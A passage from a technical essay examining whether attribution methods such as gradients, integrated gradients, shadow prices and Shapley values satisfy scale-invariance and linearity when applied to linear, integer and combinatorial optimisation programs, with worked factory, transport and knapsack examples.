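Planners seldom run into this problem, and the scale types defined by the psychologist S. S. Stevens help explain why. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he classified scales by the changes that keep them usable. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero point is a convention, and every reading x can be replaced by ax + b, where a is positive. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means none of the quantity, and readings can only be multiplied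 by a positive constant.

The factory's hours, kilos and prices are all on ratio scales, unlike pixel values, whose zero is only a convention. With zero hours the factory makes nothing, and at a price of zero it earns nothing, so a planner might want a score measured from zero.

This defends the 2022 claim better than the argument about network-like structure does, but it separates models by whether their inputs have natural zeros, which is different from separating neural networks from optimisation models. A neural network that predicts revenue from hours and kilos has inputs with natural zeros, while some linear programs have inputs without them.

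Dates are the plainest exception. Stevens put calendar dates on an interval scale and periods of time on a ratio scale, and a scheduling program often contains both. Suppose a crew can start on day 3 at the earliest and must finish by day 10, and the program maximises the number of days d that it works:

maximise d subject to t ≥ 3 and t + d ≤ 10,

where t is the starting day. The answer is 7. The slopes are 1 for the deadline and −1 for the earliest start, so gradient times input gives 10 and −3. If the office counts days from a date 100 days earlier, the inputs become 103 and 110 and the answer is still 7, but the scores are 110 and −103. The deadline seemed more than three times as important as the earliest start, and now the two seem about equal. Nobody had to adjust the program, because t moves with the dates.

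Stock measured against a target behaves similarly. A warehouse with room for 150 units and a target of 100 may record its limit as 50 above target. One more unit of room is worth the same either way, but gradient times input for the limit falls to a third of its previous value.

In *Scalings in Linear Programming*, Pekeč (1996) worked out when an optimal plan stays optimal under such changes of scale. One of his results covers a constraint whose coefficients and limit are all on the same interval scale. The optimum does not change if the decision variables always add up to 1, because the added constant then appears once on each side. Blending problems have this form. Suppose someone mixes water at 20 °C with water at 80 °C, wants the largest possible share of hot water, and must keep the average at or below 50 °C. The best share is one half, whether temperatures are in Celsius or kelvin.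 Each extra degree allowed raises that share by 1/60, so gradient times input gives the temperature limit a score of 50/60, or 0.83, in Celsius. In kelvin the score is 323.15/60, or 5.39, although the best share is the same.

Prices can also have an arbitrary zero, for example when each includes an unknown fixed amount. Pekeč proves that adding a constant to every price leaves the best plan unchanged, whatever the constant, only if all permitted plans have the same total quantity. The factory's plans differ in total quantity, and subtracting 3 from both its prices makes it best to produce nothing. Shortest-path problems have the same difficulty because routes differ in their number of edges. A route with one edge of length 5 is longer than a route with three edges of length 1, but if every edge gets 2 longer, the one-edge route becomes the shorter, at 7 against 9. When four workers are assigned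 to four jobs, the best assignment stays the same, because every assignment contains four pairs and the constant adds the same amount to each total.

### Efficiency scores and translation invariance

Researchers in data envelopment analysis have sought invariance to shifts since long before the work on saliency methods. The method rates organisations such as hospitals by comparing what each one uses and produces with a weighted combination of the others, using a linear program to choose the weights. *Translation invariance in Data Envelopment Analysis* (1990) established that shifting the data does not change the efficient frontier (the set of best performers) if the model includes a convexity constraint, which makes the weights add up to 1. As in the blending problem, if every hospital's patient count rises by 10, so does every weighted average of those counts. Without the constraint, a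 hospital could be compared with twice another hospital, and the added 10 patients would count as 20.

Researchers in data envelopment analysis had a practical reason to study invariance to shifts. Many of their models need positive data, and a profit can be negative. Adding a large constant to every profit solves this only if the model is translation invariant, as *A new family of models with generalized orientation in data envelopment analysis* (2025) notes when explaining why its own models cannot use this method. Knox Lovell and Pastor (1995) considered invariance to both units and shifts desirable. They found that no existing model had both properties, and proposed one that did.

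These properties concern the efficiency score that the program outputs, not an attribution of that score to the data. The requirement is also stricter than input invariance, because the analyst shifts the data without changing the model. Still, users of linear programs have chosen between models on this basis for over thirty years, so it is hard to argue that shifts matter only for networks.

### Changes of unit

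A change of unit is a much more common event than a change of origin, and every linear program allows it. Multiply RO1's labour constraint by 10, which amounts to counting labour in tenths of an hour:

10x₁ + 10x₂ ≤ 80.

The permitted plans and the revenue do not change. The gradient for the labour limit falls from 2 to 0.2, because a tenth of an hour is worth a tenth as much. Gradient times input stays at 80 · 0.2 = 16.

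A product's unit can also change, and Pekeč notes that the product's price and its whole column of A must then change together. If the factory counts the second product in batches of 8, a batch needs 8 hours and sells for 16, and the best plan is to make one batch. The table shows how the two changes affect the scores.

| Recording | Gradient, labour per unit of product 2 | Gradient, labour limit | Gradient times input, both |
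|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, single units | −16 | 2 | −16 and 16 |
| Tenths of an hour, single units | −1.6 | 0.2 | −16 and 16 |
| Hours, batches of 8 | −2 | 2 | −16 and 16 |

This table also explains why Steinmann and colleagues found the gradient skewed in RO1, where labour per unit scores eight times as much as the labour limit. The slope formulas make that ratio equal to the number of units made. Changing the unit of labour leaves the ratio at 8, but counting the product in batches of 8 reduces it to 1. They therefore object to a dependence on units, which input invariance would forbid.

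Ranking constraints by gradient depends on units, just as the ranking of temperature and humidity did. If RO1's products sold for 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 2, the best plan would be (2, 6), earning 18, and both resources would have a shadow price of 1. If labour is recorded in minutes, its gradient drops to 1/60 and steel looks sixty times as important. If steel is recorded in grams and labour stays in hours, labour looks a thousand times as important. Gradient times input gives 8 to labour and 10 to steel whatever the units.

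The shadow price is still useful. A manager who can hire an extra hour for 1.50 needs to know that the hour would earn 2, and the 16 from gradient times input does not help with that decision.

Solvers routinely change units automatically, because numbers of similar size make the arithmetic more reliable. *Harder, better, faster, stronger* (2022), which is about large energy system models, proves that multiplying rows and columns by positive numbers gives an equivalent program. A solver that does this has to convert its answers back. In the scheme given in *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026), each original shadow price is the scaled one times the factor applied to its row, which for the factory is 0.2 · 10 = 2. *A factorisation-based regularised interior point method using the augmented system* (2025) warns that shadow prices recovered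 from its internal form may still slightly violate the sign that the user expects. Fellahi describes a related problem with modelling languages, which rewrite a program before solving it, so that a solver's diagnostics refer to the rewritten variables and not to the ones the user typed.

A common way to avoid dependence on units is to use percentage changes. Fellahi's library, for instance, tests robustness with relative changes of 1 or 5 percent. For small changes, this is equivalent to gradient times input. One percent more labour is 0.08 hours, worth 0.16, which is one percent of the score of 16, and the result is the same in minutes. But like gradient times input, this method depends on the choice of origin. If labour is measured as the 3 hours left after the standing order, one percent more is worth only 0.06.

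Normalising all the data together does not stop the result from depending on the choice of units. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* measures how fast the optimal value can change when each entry of A, b and w may vary by a stated amount. Multiplying all these amounts by the same factor increases the result, so the paper also gives a version that removes the factor by dividing by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares. That sum adds squared hours to squared kilos, so switching labour alone from hours to minutes would still change the result.

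As with temperatures, integrated gradients avoids both problems if the user converts the baseline along with the data.

### Whole-number decisions

An integer program permits fewer of these changes, because the recorded decision has to remain a whole number. Shifting the origin by a whole number leaves the program equivalent, but any other shift changes it. For example, the factory with 8.5 hours of labour makes 8 units under the integer program and earns 16. If production is measured from a plan of 5 units, the labour limit becomes 3.5, the solver returns z = 3, and the factory still makes 8 units. If production is measured from 5.5, the limit becomes 3 and the solver again returns z = 3, but this now means 8.5 units and revenue of 17.

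In an integer program, a product's unit generally can't be changed, because quantities must be whole numbers. If a factory counts in batches of 3 and the solver allows only whole batches, the factory can make 6 units but not 8. Stevens called counting the foremost ratio scale, a type of scale whose unit can be changed. That seems right for eggs in a shop, where half a dozen is an acceptable quantity, but an integer program doesn't allow half a batch.

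Changing a constraint's units does not change which plans it allows. For example, 10x₁ + 10x₂ ≤ 85 allows the same whole-number plans as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8.5, and a knapsack's weights and capacity can both be in grams or both in kilograms.

The only way to recode a yes-or-no decision while keeping the values 1 and 0 is to swap them, which is a natural change to make. Suppose three items weigh 4, 5 and 6 and the knapsack holds 10. If 1 marks an item to pack, the marked items must weigh at most 10 in total. If 1 marks an item to leave behind, they must weigh at least 5. The swap changes the number in the constraint from 10 to 5 without changing the choice being modelled.

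Prices can still be converted to another currency. Pekeč (1996), in *Hypergraph Optimization Problems*, uses this to explain why yes-or-no programs nearly always add up the values of the chosen items. Suppose a program multiplied the values instead, and had to choose between one item worth 3 and a pair of items worth 2 each. In the original currency, the pair wins by 4 to 3. In a currency whose unit is worth twice as much, the single item is worth 1.5 and the paired items are worth 1 each, so the single item wins by 1.5 to 1. Pekeč proves that, given some further conditions, only linear objectives rule out such reversals. By his own account, the most restrictive condition is that the effect of changing one item's value must not depend on the other values.

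In the integer factory, gradient-based scores do not distinguish good recodings from bad ones. At 8.5 hours, a small change in the labour limit has no effect on revenue, so the gradient and gradient times input give the limit a score of zero in any unit and from any origin. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero hours also gives zero, because it misses the jumps in revenue. All three methods pass every version of the test for the labour limit only because they always score it zero. Removing the labour constraint still gives −4, as in the linear program, and this score is informative and the same in every admissible recoding.

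## Linearity tested on optimisation models: sums, cost shares and solver gradients

The usual way to combine two linear programs is to keep one set of constraints and add the objectives. The optimal values then do not add. Let the constraints be x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0. Maximising x₁ gives 1 and maximising x₂ gives 1, but maximising x₁ + x₂ also gives 1, because the constraints do not allow both variables to equal 1 at once.

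If the limit is an input b instead of 1, all three optimal values equal b. At b = 1, gradient times input therefore gives the limit a score of 1 in each program. The two separate programs' scores add up to 2, but the combined program's score is 1. This does not violate linearity, because the axiom applies only when a model's output is the sum of the other two outputs. That sum is 2b, and the combined program's output is b.

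The same thing happens in the factory RO1. If only the first product had a price, of 1, the factory would earn 5. If only the second had a price, of 2, it would earn 16. With both prices it earns 16, not 21. The optimum for a sum of objectives equals the sum of the optima only if one plan is best for both. Linearity therefore does not apply to the most common kind of sum. This is perhaps the best defence of the claim by Steinmann and colleagues that linearity matters less for linear programs.

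### Separate programs and fixed prices

Scores do add up for other sums. Suppose the factory's owner has a second factory with the same technology, 6 hours of labour and 12 kilos of steel. Its best plan is to make 6 units of the second product, which earns 12, so the two factories together earn 28. Raising the second product's price by 1 would bring in 8 more at the first factory and 6 more at the second, and gradient times input gives that price a score of 16 + 12 = 28. If the owner wrote both factories into one program with four decision variables, linearity would require the price to get the same score.

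This equality can fail when more than one set of shadow prices is valid. If the solver returns the shadow prices (2, 0) for RO5 alone but the equally valid (1, 1) when RO5 is part of a larger program, gradient times input for the labour limit of 10 hours falls from 20 to 10. The optimal value has not changed, so the drop comes entirely from which shadow prices the solver returns.

Linearity also applies within a single program if the prices w are fixed. The optimal value is then a weighted sum of the decisions, with the prices as weights, so

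a(O) = Σⱼ wⱼ · a(Sⱼ),

where O is the objective map and Sⱼ gives the optimal quantity of product j. Take the version of RO1 in which the products sell for 3 and 2 and the best plan is (2, 6). Gradient times input gives these scores:

| Quantity explained | Labour limit | Steel limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the first product | −8 | 10 | 2 |
| Units of the second product | 16 | −10 | 6 |
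| Revenue | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The last row is three times the first plus twice the second. The underlying slopes show why an hour of labour is worth 1. With one more hour, the factory makes one unit fewer of the first product and two more of the second, so it loses 3 and gains 4. If the revenue score disagreed with the product scores, a manager could not explain the value of an hour in this way.

This kind of consistency can hold even when individual scores are misleading. In the tied shortest-path case, removing an irrelevant edge made the solver switch routes, so the edge appeared to influence the decisions. Its scores for those decisions sum to zero when weighted by the edges' lengths, which matches its score for the route's length.

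If the prices are also inputs, the weights are no longer fixed and the equation does not apply. The derivative of revenue with respect to a price includes the quantity sold, which does not appear in the scores for the decisions.

### Explanations of a plan and its value

Otto, Kurtz and Birbil ask for a similar consistency in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*. Their method, CLEMO, extends LIME. It solves the program for many randomly altered versions of its data θ. It then fits one simple model, g_f, to the optimal value and another to each decision, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Let g_x be the list of predicted decisions, f(x; θ) the value of a plan x, and X(θ) the set of plans that the constraints allow. The explanation is coherent at θ if

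f(g_x(θ); θ) = g_f(θ) and g_x(θ) ∈ X(θ).

In words, the predicted plan must earn the predicted value, and the constraints must allow it. The measure of incoherence penalises departures from both conditions:

λ₁ · (g_f(θ) − f(g_x(θ); θ))² + λ₂ · (total amount by which g_x(θ) exceeds the constraints).

CLEMO minimises this penalty plus the prediction error, summed over the weighted samples. Otto and colleagues use a penalty because there may be no simple models that meet both conditions exactly.

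Linearity matters for the first condition. Suppose the objective's coefficients are fixed and an analyst fits each linear model separately by least squares, using the same samples and weights. Otto and colleagues prove that if each fit has a unique solution, the predicted plan always earns the predicted value. As with LIME on fixed samples, the fit for a weighted sum of decisions is the weighted sum of their fits.

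One example is the problem of maximising 3x subject to x ≤ b and x ≤ 1, with b sampled at 0, 1 and 2 with equal weights. For these values of b, the best x is 0, 1 and 1, and the best value is 0, 3 and 3. Least squares without a constant term gives 0.6b for x and 1.8b for the value, so the first condition holds, as linearity guarantees. Linearity does not guarantee the second condition, which fails here because the predicted x at b = 2 is 1.2, above the limit of 1.

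Enforcing the second condition can cause the first to fail. In this example, a penalty on infeasible plans would push the slope for x below 0.6. The slope for the value would fall by less than three times that drop, because the value model also has to fit the sampled values. The two predictions would then no longer match exactly.

The paper motivates coherence with another small program: maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to 4x₁ + ax₂ ≤ 10, where a is 4.1. Separate linear fits on a few samples give 0.11a for x₁ and 0.59a for x₂. At a = 4.1 this is a plan of about (0.45, 2.42), which is incoherent because it needs 11.7 of a resource limited to 10. The explanation is also inaccurate, since the true optimum is (2.5, 0). The optimal plan jumps as a passes 4, and a linear fit cannot reproduce that jump.

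Three experiments compare CLEMO with separate fits:

- In the shortest-path problem, a single parameter changes the costs of the edges.
- The knapsack experiment uses 40 problems of four types, with 25 items each. It varies the items' values and weights and allows fractions of items, so these are linear programs.
- In the vehicle-routing problem, four vehicles serve 16 clients, and a Google heuristic searches for a good set of routes for five seconds. The inputs are the clients' demands and the costs of travel between clients and depot.

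| Problem | Fit | Prediction error | Incoherence, value | Incoherence, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Separate | 680 | 112.52 | 54.55 |
| Shortest path | CLEMO | 678 | 6.91 | 21.08 |
| Knapsack, range over four types | Separate | 437 to 1,111 | 0.24 to 1.39 | 5.49 to 9.90 |
| Knapsack, range over four types | CLEMO | 479 to 1,241 | 0.08 to 0.58 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Vehicle routing | Separate | 1,211 | 12.35 | 802.55 |
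| Vehicle routing | CLEMO | 1,202 | 11.77 | 780.26 |

On the shortest-path problem, CLEMO removed 94% of the first kind of incoherence with almost no loss of accuracy. On the knapsack problems, it removed around 60% of the first kind and nearly all of the second. The paper reports that error on the knapsack problems rose by roughly 20%, but the increase calculated from its printed averages is 10 to 12%. On vehicle routing, the most realistic of the three, CLEMO reduced the first kind by only 5% and the second by only 3%, although the paper describes the result as significantly more coherent.

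The knapsack experiment also included separately fitted decision trees. These predicted better than the linear models, but their incoherence in the value was about 20 to 27 times as high. This fits the argument from linearity, since each tree chooses its own splits and the tree for a weighted sum is therefore not the weighted sum of the trees. However, the theorem does not strictly apply here, because the item values varied between samples.

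The measure adds up violations in whatever units the constraints use, so recording a labour limit in minutes instead of hours makes the same violation count 60 times as much. Otto and colleagues evaluate accuracy, coherence and stability, but do not test whether people understand a program better when its explanations agree.

### Sharing the cost of a transport plan

Cost accounting gives linearity a more practical purpose. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, consider a supplier who ships goods from several origins to several destinations at the lowest total cost. A linear program finds the cheapest plan, and the supplier must then decide what each destination should pay. Their example has two origins with 20 units each and two destinations, A and B, that want 20 units each. The costs per unit are:

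| | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| From origin 1 | 10 | 15 |
| From origin 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest plan supplies A from origin 2 and B from origin 1, at a total cost of 20,300. If each destination paid for its own shipments, A would pay 20,000 and B only 300, even though A is cheaper to reach from either origin. A is supplied from origin 2 only because supplying B from there would cost even more.

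The Aumann–Shapley rule applies integrated gradients with a zero baseline to the two demands, so they rise together from zero. Until total demand reaches 20, origin 1 can serve everyone, and an extra unit costs 10 at A or 15 at B. After that, an extra unit at A has to come from origin 2 and costs 1,000. An extra unit at B costs 1,005, because it takes 15 to ship from origin 1 and moves one of A's units to origin 2, which adds 990. Each stage covers half the path, so the average prices are 505 at A and 510 at B.

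| Charging rule | Price at A | Price at B | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own shipments | 1,000 | 15 | 20,300 |
| Shadow prices | 1,000 | 1,005 | 40,100 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 505 | 510 | 20,300 |

Samet and colleagues prove that, for transportation problems, the Aumann–Shapley rule is the only pricing rule that satisfies five axioms. The prices must cover the cost exactly, and the prices for a sum of two cost functions must be the sums of their separate prices (additivity). No price may be negative if costs never fall as demand rises. Goods that affect the cost in the same way must have the same price, and changing a good's unit of measurement must rescale its price accordingly. Shadow prices need not cover the cost exactly, but they satisfy the other four axioms, at least for smooth cost functions. Additivity therefore does not distinguish the two rules.

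The second axiom, linearity, applies in the economic model to goods such as wheat and oil. These have separate stocks and transport costs, so the total cost is the sum of the costs of two programs solved separately. The axiom does not extend to splitting the cost of each route into fuel and tolls. That split is again a sum of objectives over one set of constraints, and the plan that uses the least fuel may not be the plan with the lowest tolls.

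The proof needed extra work because optimal costs have kinks. Samet and colleagues point out that a linear program can compute max(x₁, x₂), for which the formula fails when the two inputs are equal. Transportation problems avoid this failure because their kinks occur only where a weighted sum of the demands, with nonnegative weights, reaches a fixed level. Increasing all demands proportionally crosses each level at most once. Because the cost is piecewise linear, an algorithm can find these crossings and compute the prices exactly as a finite sum.

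The rule suits a public monopoly that has to recover its costs. Samet and colleagues note that in a market with many small producers and consumers, competition would set the prices, which would generally differ from those the rule gives.

### Shadow prices as shares of the optimal value

In the transport example, shadow prices collected almost twice the cost. In the factory they divide the revenue exactly. To see why, fix A and w, let b be the input, and raise all the limits together from zero. With t times the resources, the factory makes t times as much of everything and earns t times the revenue, and the shadow prices y do not change. The score from integrated gradients is therefore

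bᵢ · ∫₀¹ yᵢ dt = bᵢyᵢ,

which is also gradient times input. By the duality theorem of linear programming, these scores add up to the optimal value, as 16 for labour and 0 for steel do in RO1.

The transport example differs because the demands rose from zero while the stocks stayed at 20. If the stocks are also inputs that start from zero, the shadow prices in the table give the demands scores of 20,000 and 20,100, origin 1's stock a score of −19,800 and origin 2's stock a score of 0. These add up to 20,300. The demands' scores alone exceed this total by 19,800, which is the saving made possible by the cheap origin's stock. Linearity does not settle whether the stocks are part of what the scores explain, so the user has to decide.

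Shadow prices have also been used to divide earnings. Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, considers owners who pool their resources, make goods and sell them at market prices. Each owner receives the value of the resources they contributed, at the shadow prices. No group of owners could then earn more by leaving and producing on its own. Divisions with this property form the core, and Owen used duality to prove that the core of these games is never empty.

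Perea, Puerto and Fernández (2012), in *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes*, object that Owen allocations can leave an indispensable owner with nothing. In their example, three owners together earn 4. The second owner holds two resources that both products need, and without them the other two owners earn nothing. But the best plan does not use those resources up, so their shadow prices are zero, and the owners receive 3, 0 and 1. RO1's steel gets zero in the same way. Perea and colleagues show that an allocation in the core cannot always avoid this.

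In the example, the owners' Shapley values, calculated from the earnings of each group, are 1.5, 2 and 0.5. Allocation by Shapley values and allocation by shadow prices are both additive across separate production processes, at least when the shadow prices are unique. Shadow prices measure what a little more of a resource would add, while Shapley values also take into account what happens when an owner is absent.

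### Substitute gradients for discrete solvers

A discrete solver's decision changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless for training a neural network that contains the solver. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) introduces a substitute gradient for solvers that minimise a linear cost.

Let w be the costs, y(w) the solver's decision and r·y the quantity that later layers compute from the decision, where r is called the readout here. The method adds a multiple of the readout to the costs, solves the problem again and divides the change in the decision by the step λ:

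gradient = ( y(w + λr) − y(w) ) / λ.

This is the true gradient of a different function, which replaces each jump with a ramp. With a small λ, that function stays close to the original but is flat in most places. A larger λ makes the gradient nonzero more often.

Suppose the solver chooses the cheaper of two options with costs (0, 1). Its decision is (1, 0), meaning the first option. With a step of 0.5, different readouts give these results:

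| Readout | Altered costs | New decision | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| (8, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The second readout is four times the first, so linearity requires its gradient to be four times (0, 0), which is still (0, 0). The third is twice the second, so its gradient should be (−4, 4). The method meets neither requirement, because a larger readout makes the ramp wider instead of steeper. For a readout of 1, the ramp covers cost differences between 0 and 0.5, which excludes the actual difference of 1. For a readout of 4, it covers differences up to 2, which includes it. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) describes the method as a one-step finite difference in the direction of the incoming gradient. Linearity fails because the direction and length of that step depend on the readout.

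Adjusting the step for the size of the readout would not solve the problem. With a step of 1.5, the two entries of the decision can be scored separately. The readout (1, 0) makes the solver switch options and gives (−⅔, ⅔). The readout (0, 1) only raises the cost of the rejected option, so it gives (0, 0). Exactly one option is always chosen, so any change in one entry cancels the change in the other. Their scores should therefore sum to zero, but they sum to (−⅔, ⅔).

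This asymmetry makes sense in training, where r·y stands for the network's error. The method looks for a decision with a lower error, so if the current decision already has the lowest error, there is nothing to correct. Vlastelica and colleagues used the method to train networks around solvers for shortest paths, matchings and travelling-salesman tours, with steps of about 10 to 20. But someone who uses the same gradients as attributions cannot assume that the scores for a knapsack's total value match the scores for its items.

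Steinmann and colleagues cite a different technique for differentiating integer programs, so the example does not show that their knapsack scores break linearity. A user can test any such software for linearity by fixing the items' values, scoring every decision, and checking whether the sum of the scores, weighted by those values, equals the score for the total value.

Adding random noise to the costs also smooths a solver. If the noise has a fixed distribution, the average decision changes smoothly, and its gradient is linear in the readout. For the two options, suppose the noise in the cost difference is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The solver then picks the first option 84% of the time. The gradient is about (−0.24, 0.24) for the readout (1, 0), four times that for (4, 0), and (0.24, −0.24) for (0, 1). However, these scores explain the average decision under noisy costs, not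 the one the solver made.

Occlusion avoids the difficulty because it uses only the solver's actual outputs. In the knapsack case KS3, removing item 2 replaces an item worth 15 with others worth 7 in total. Item 2's entry in the decision falls by 1, and the entries for its replacements each rise by 1. Weighting these changes by value and summing them gives a drop of 15 − 7 = 8, which equals item 2's score for the total value.

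Shapley values have the same advantage. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) applies them to systems in which a forecast feeds an optimisation program. The players are sources of information, settings of the program or both, and the payoff is the value of the resulting decision. In case studies on electricity storage and ambulance coverage, explanations of the forecast were often a poor guide to the value of the information. A small change in a forecast may alter the decision when a large one would not.

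By linearity, the daily Shapley scores add up to the score for the year if a battery starts each day with the same charge and each day is a separate program. If the battery carries charge overnight, today's plan affects what it can earn tomorrow, so an operator who wants scores for the year has to define the game over the whole year. Linearity cannot be used to convert scores for the forecast into scores for the decision, because the optimiser is not a weighted sum.
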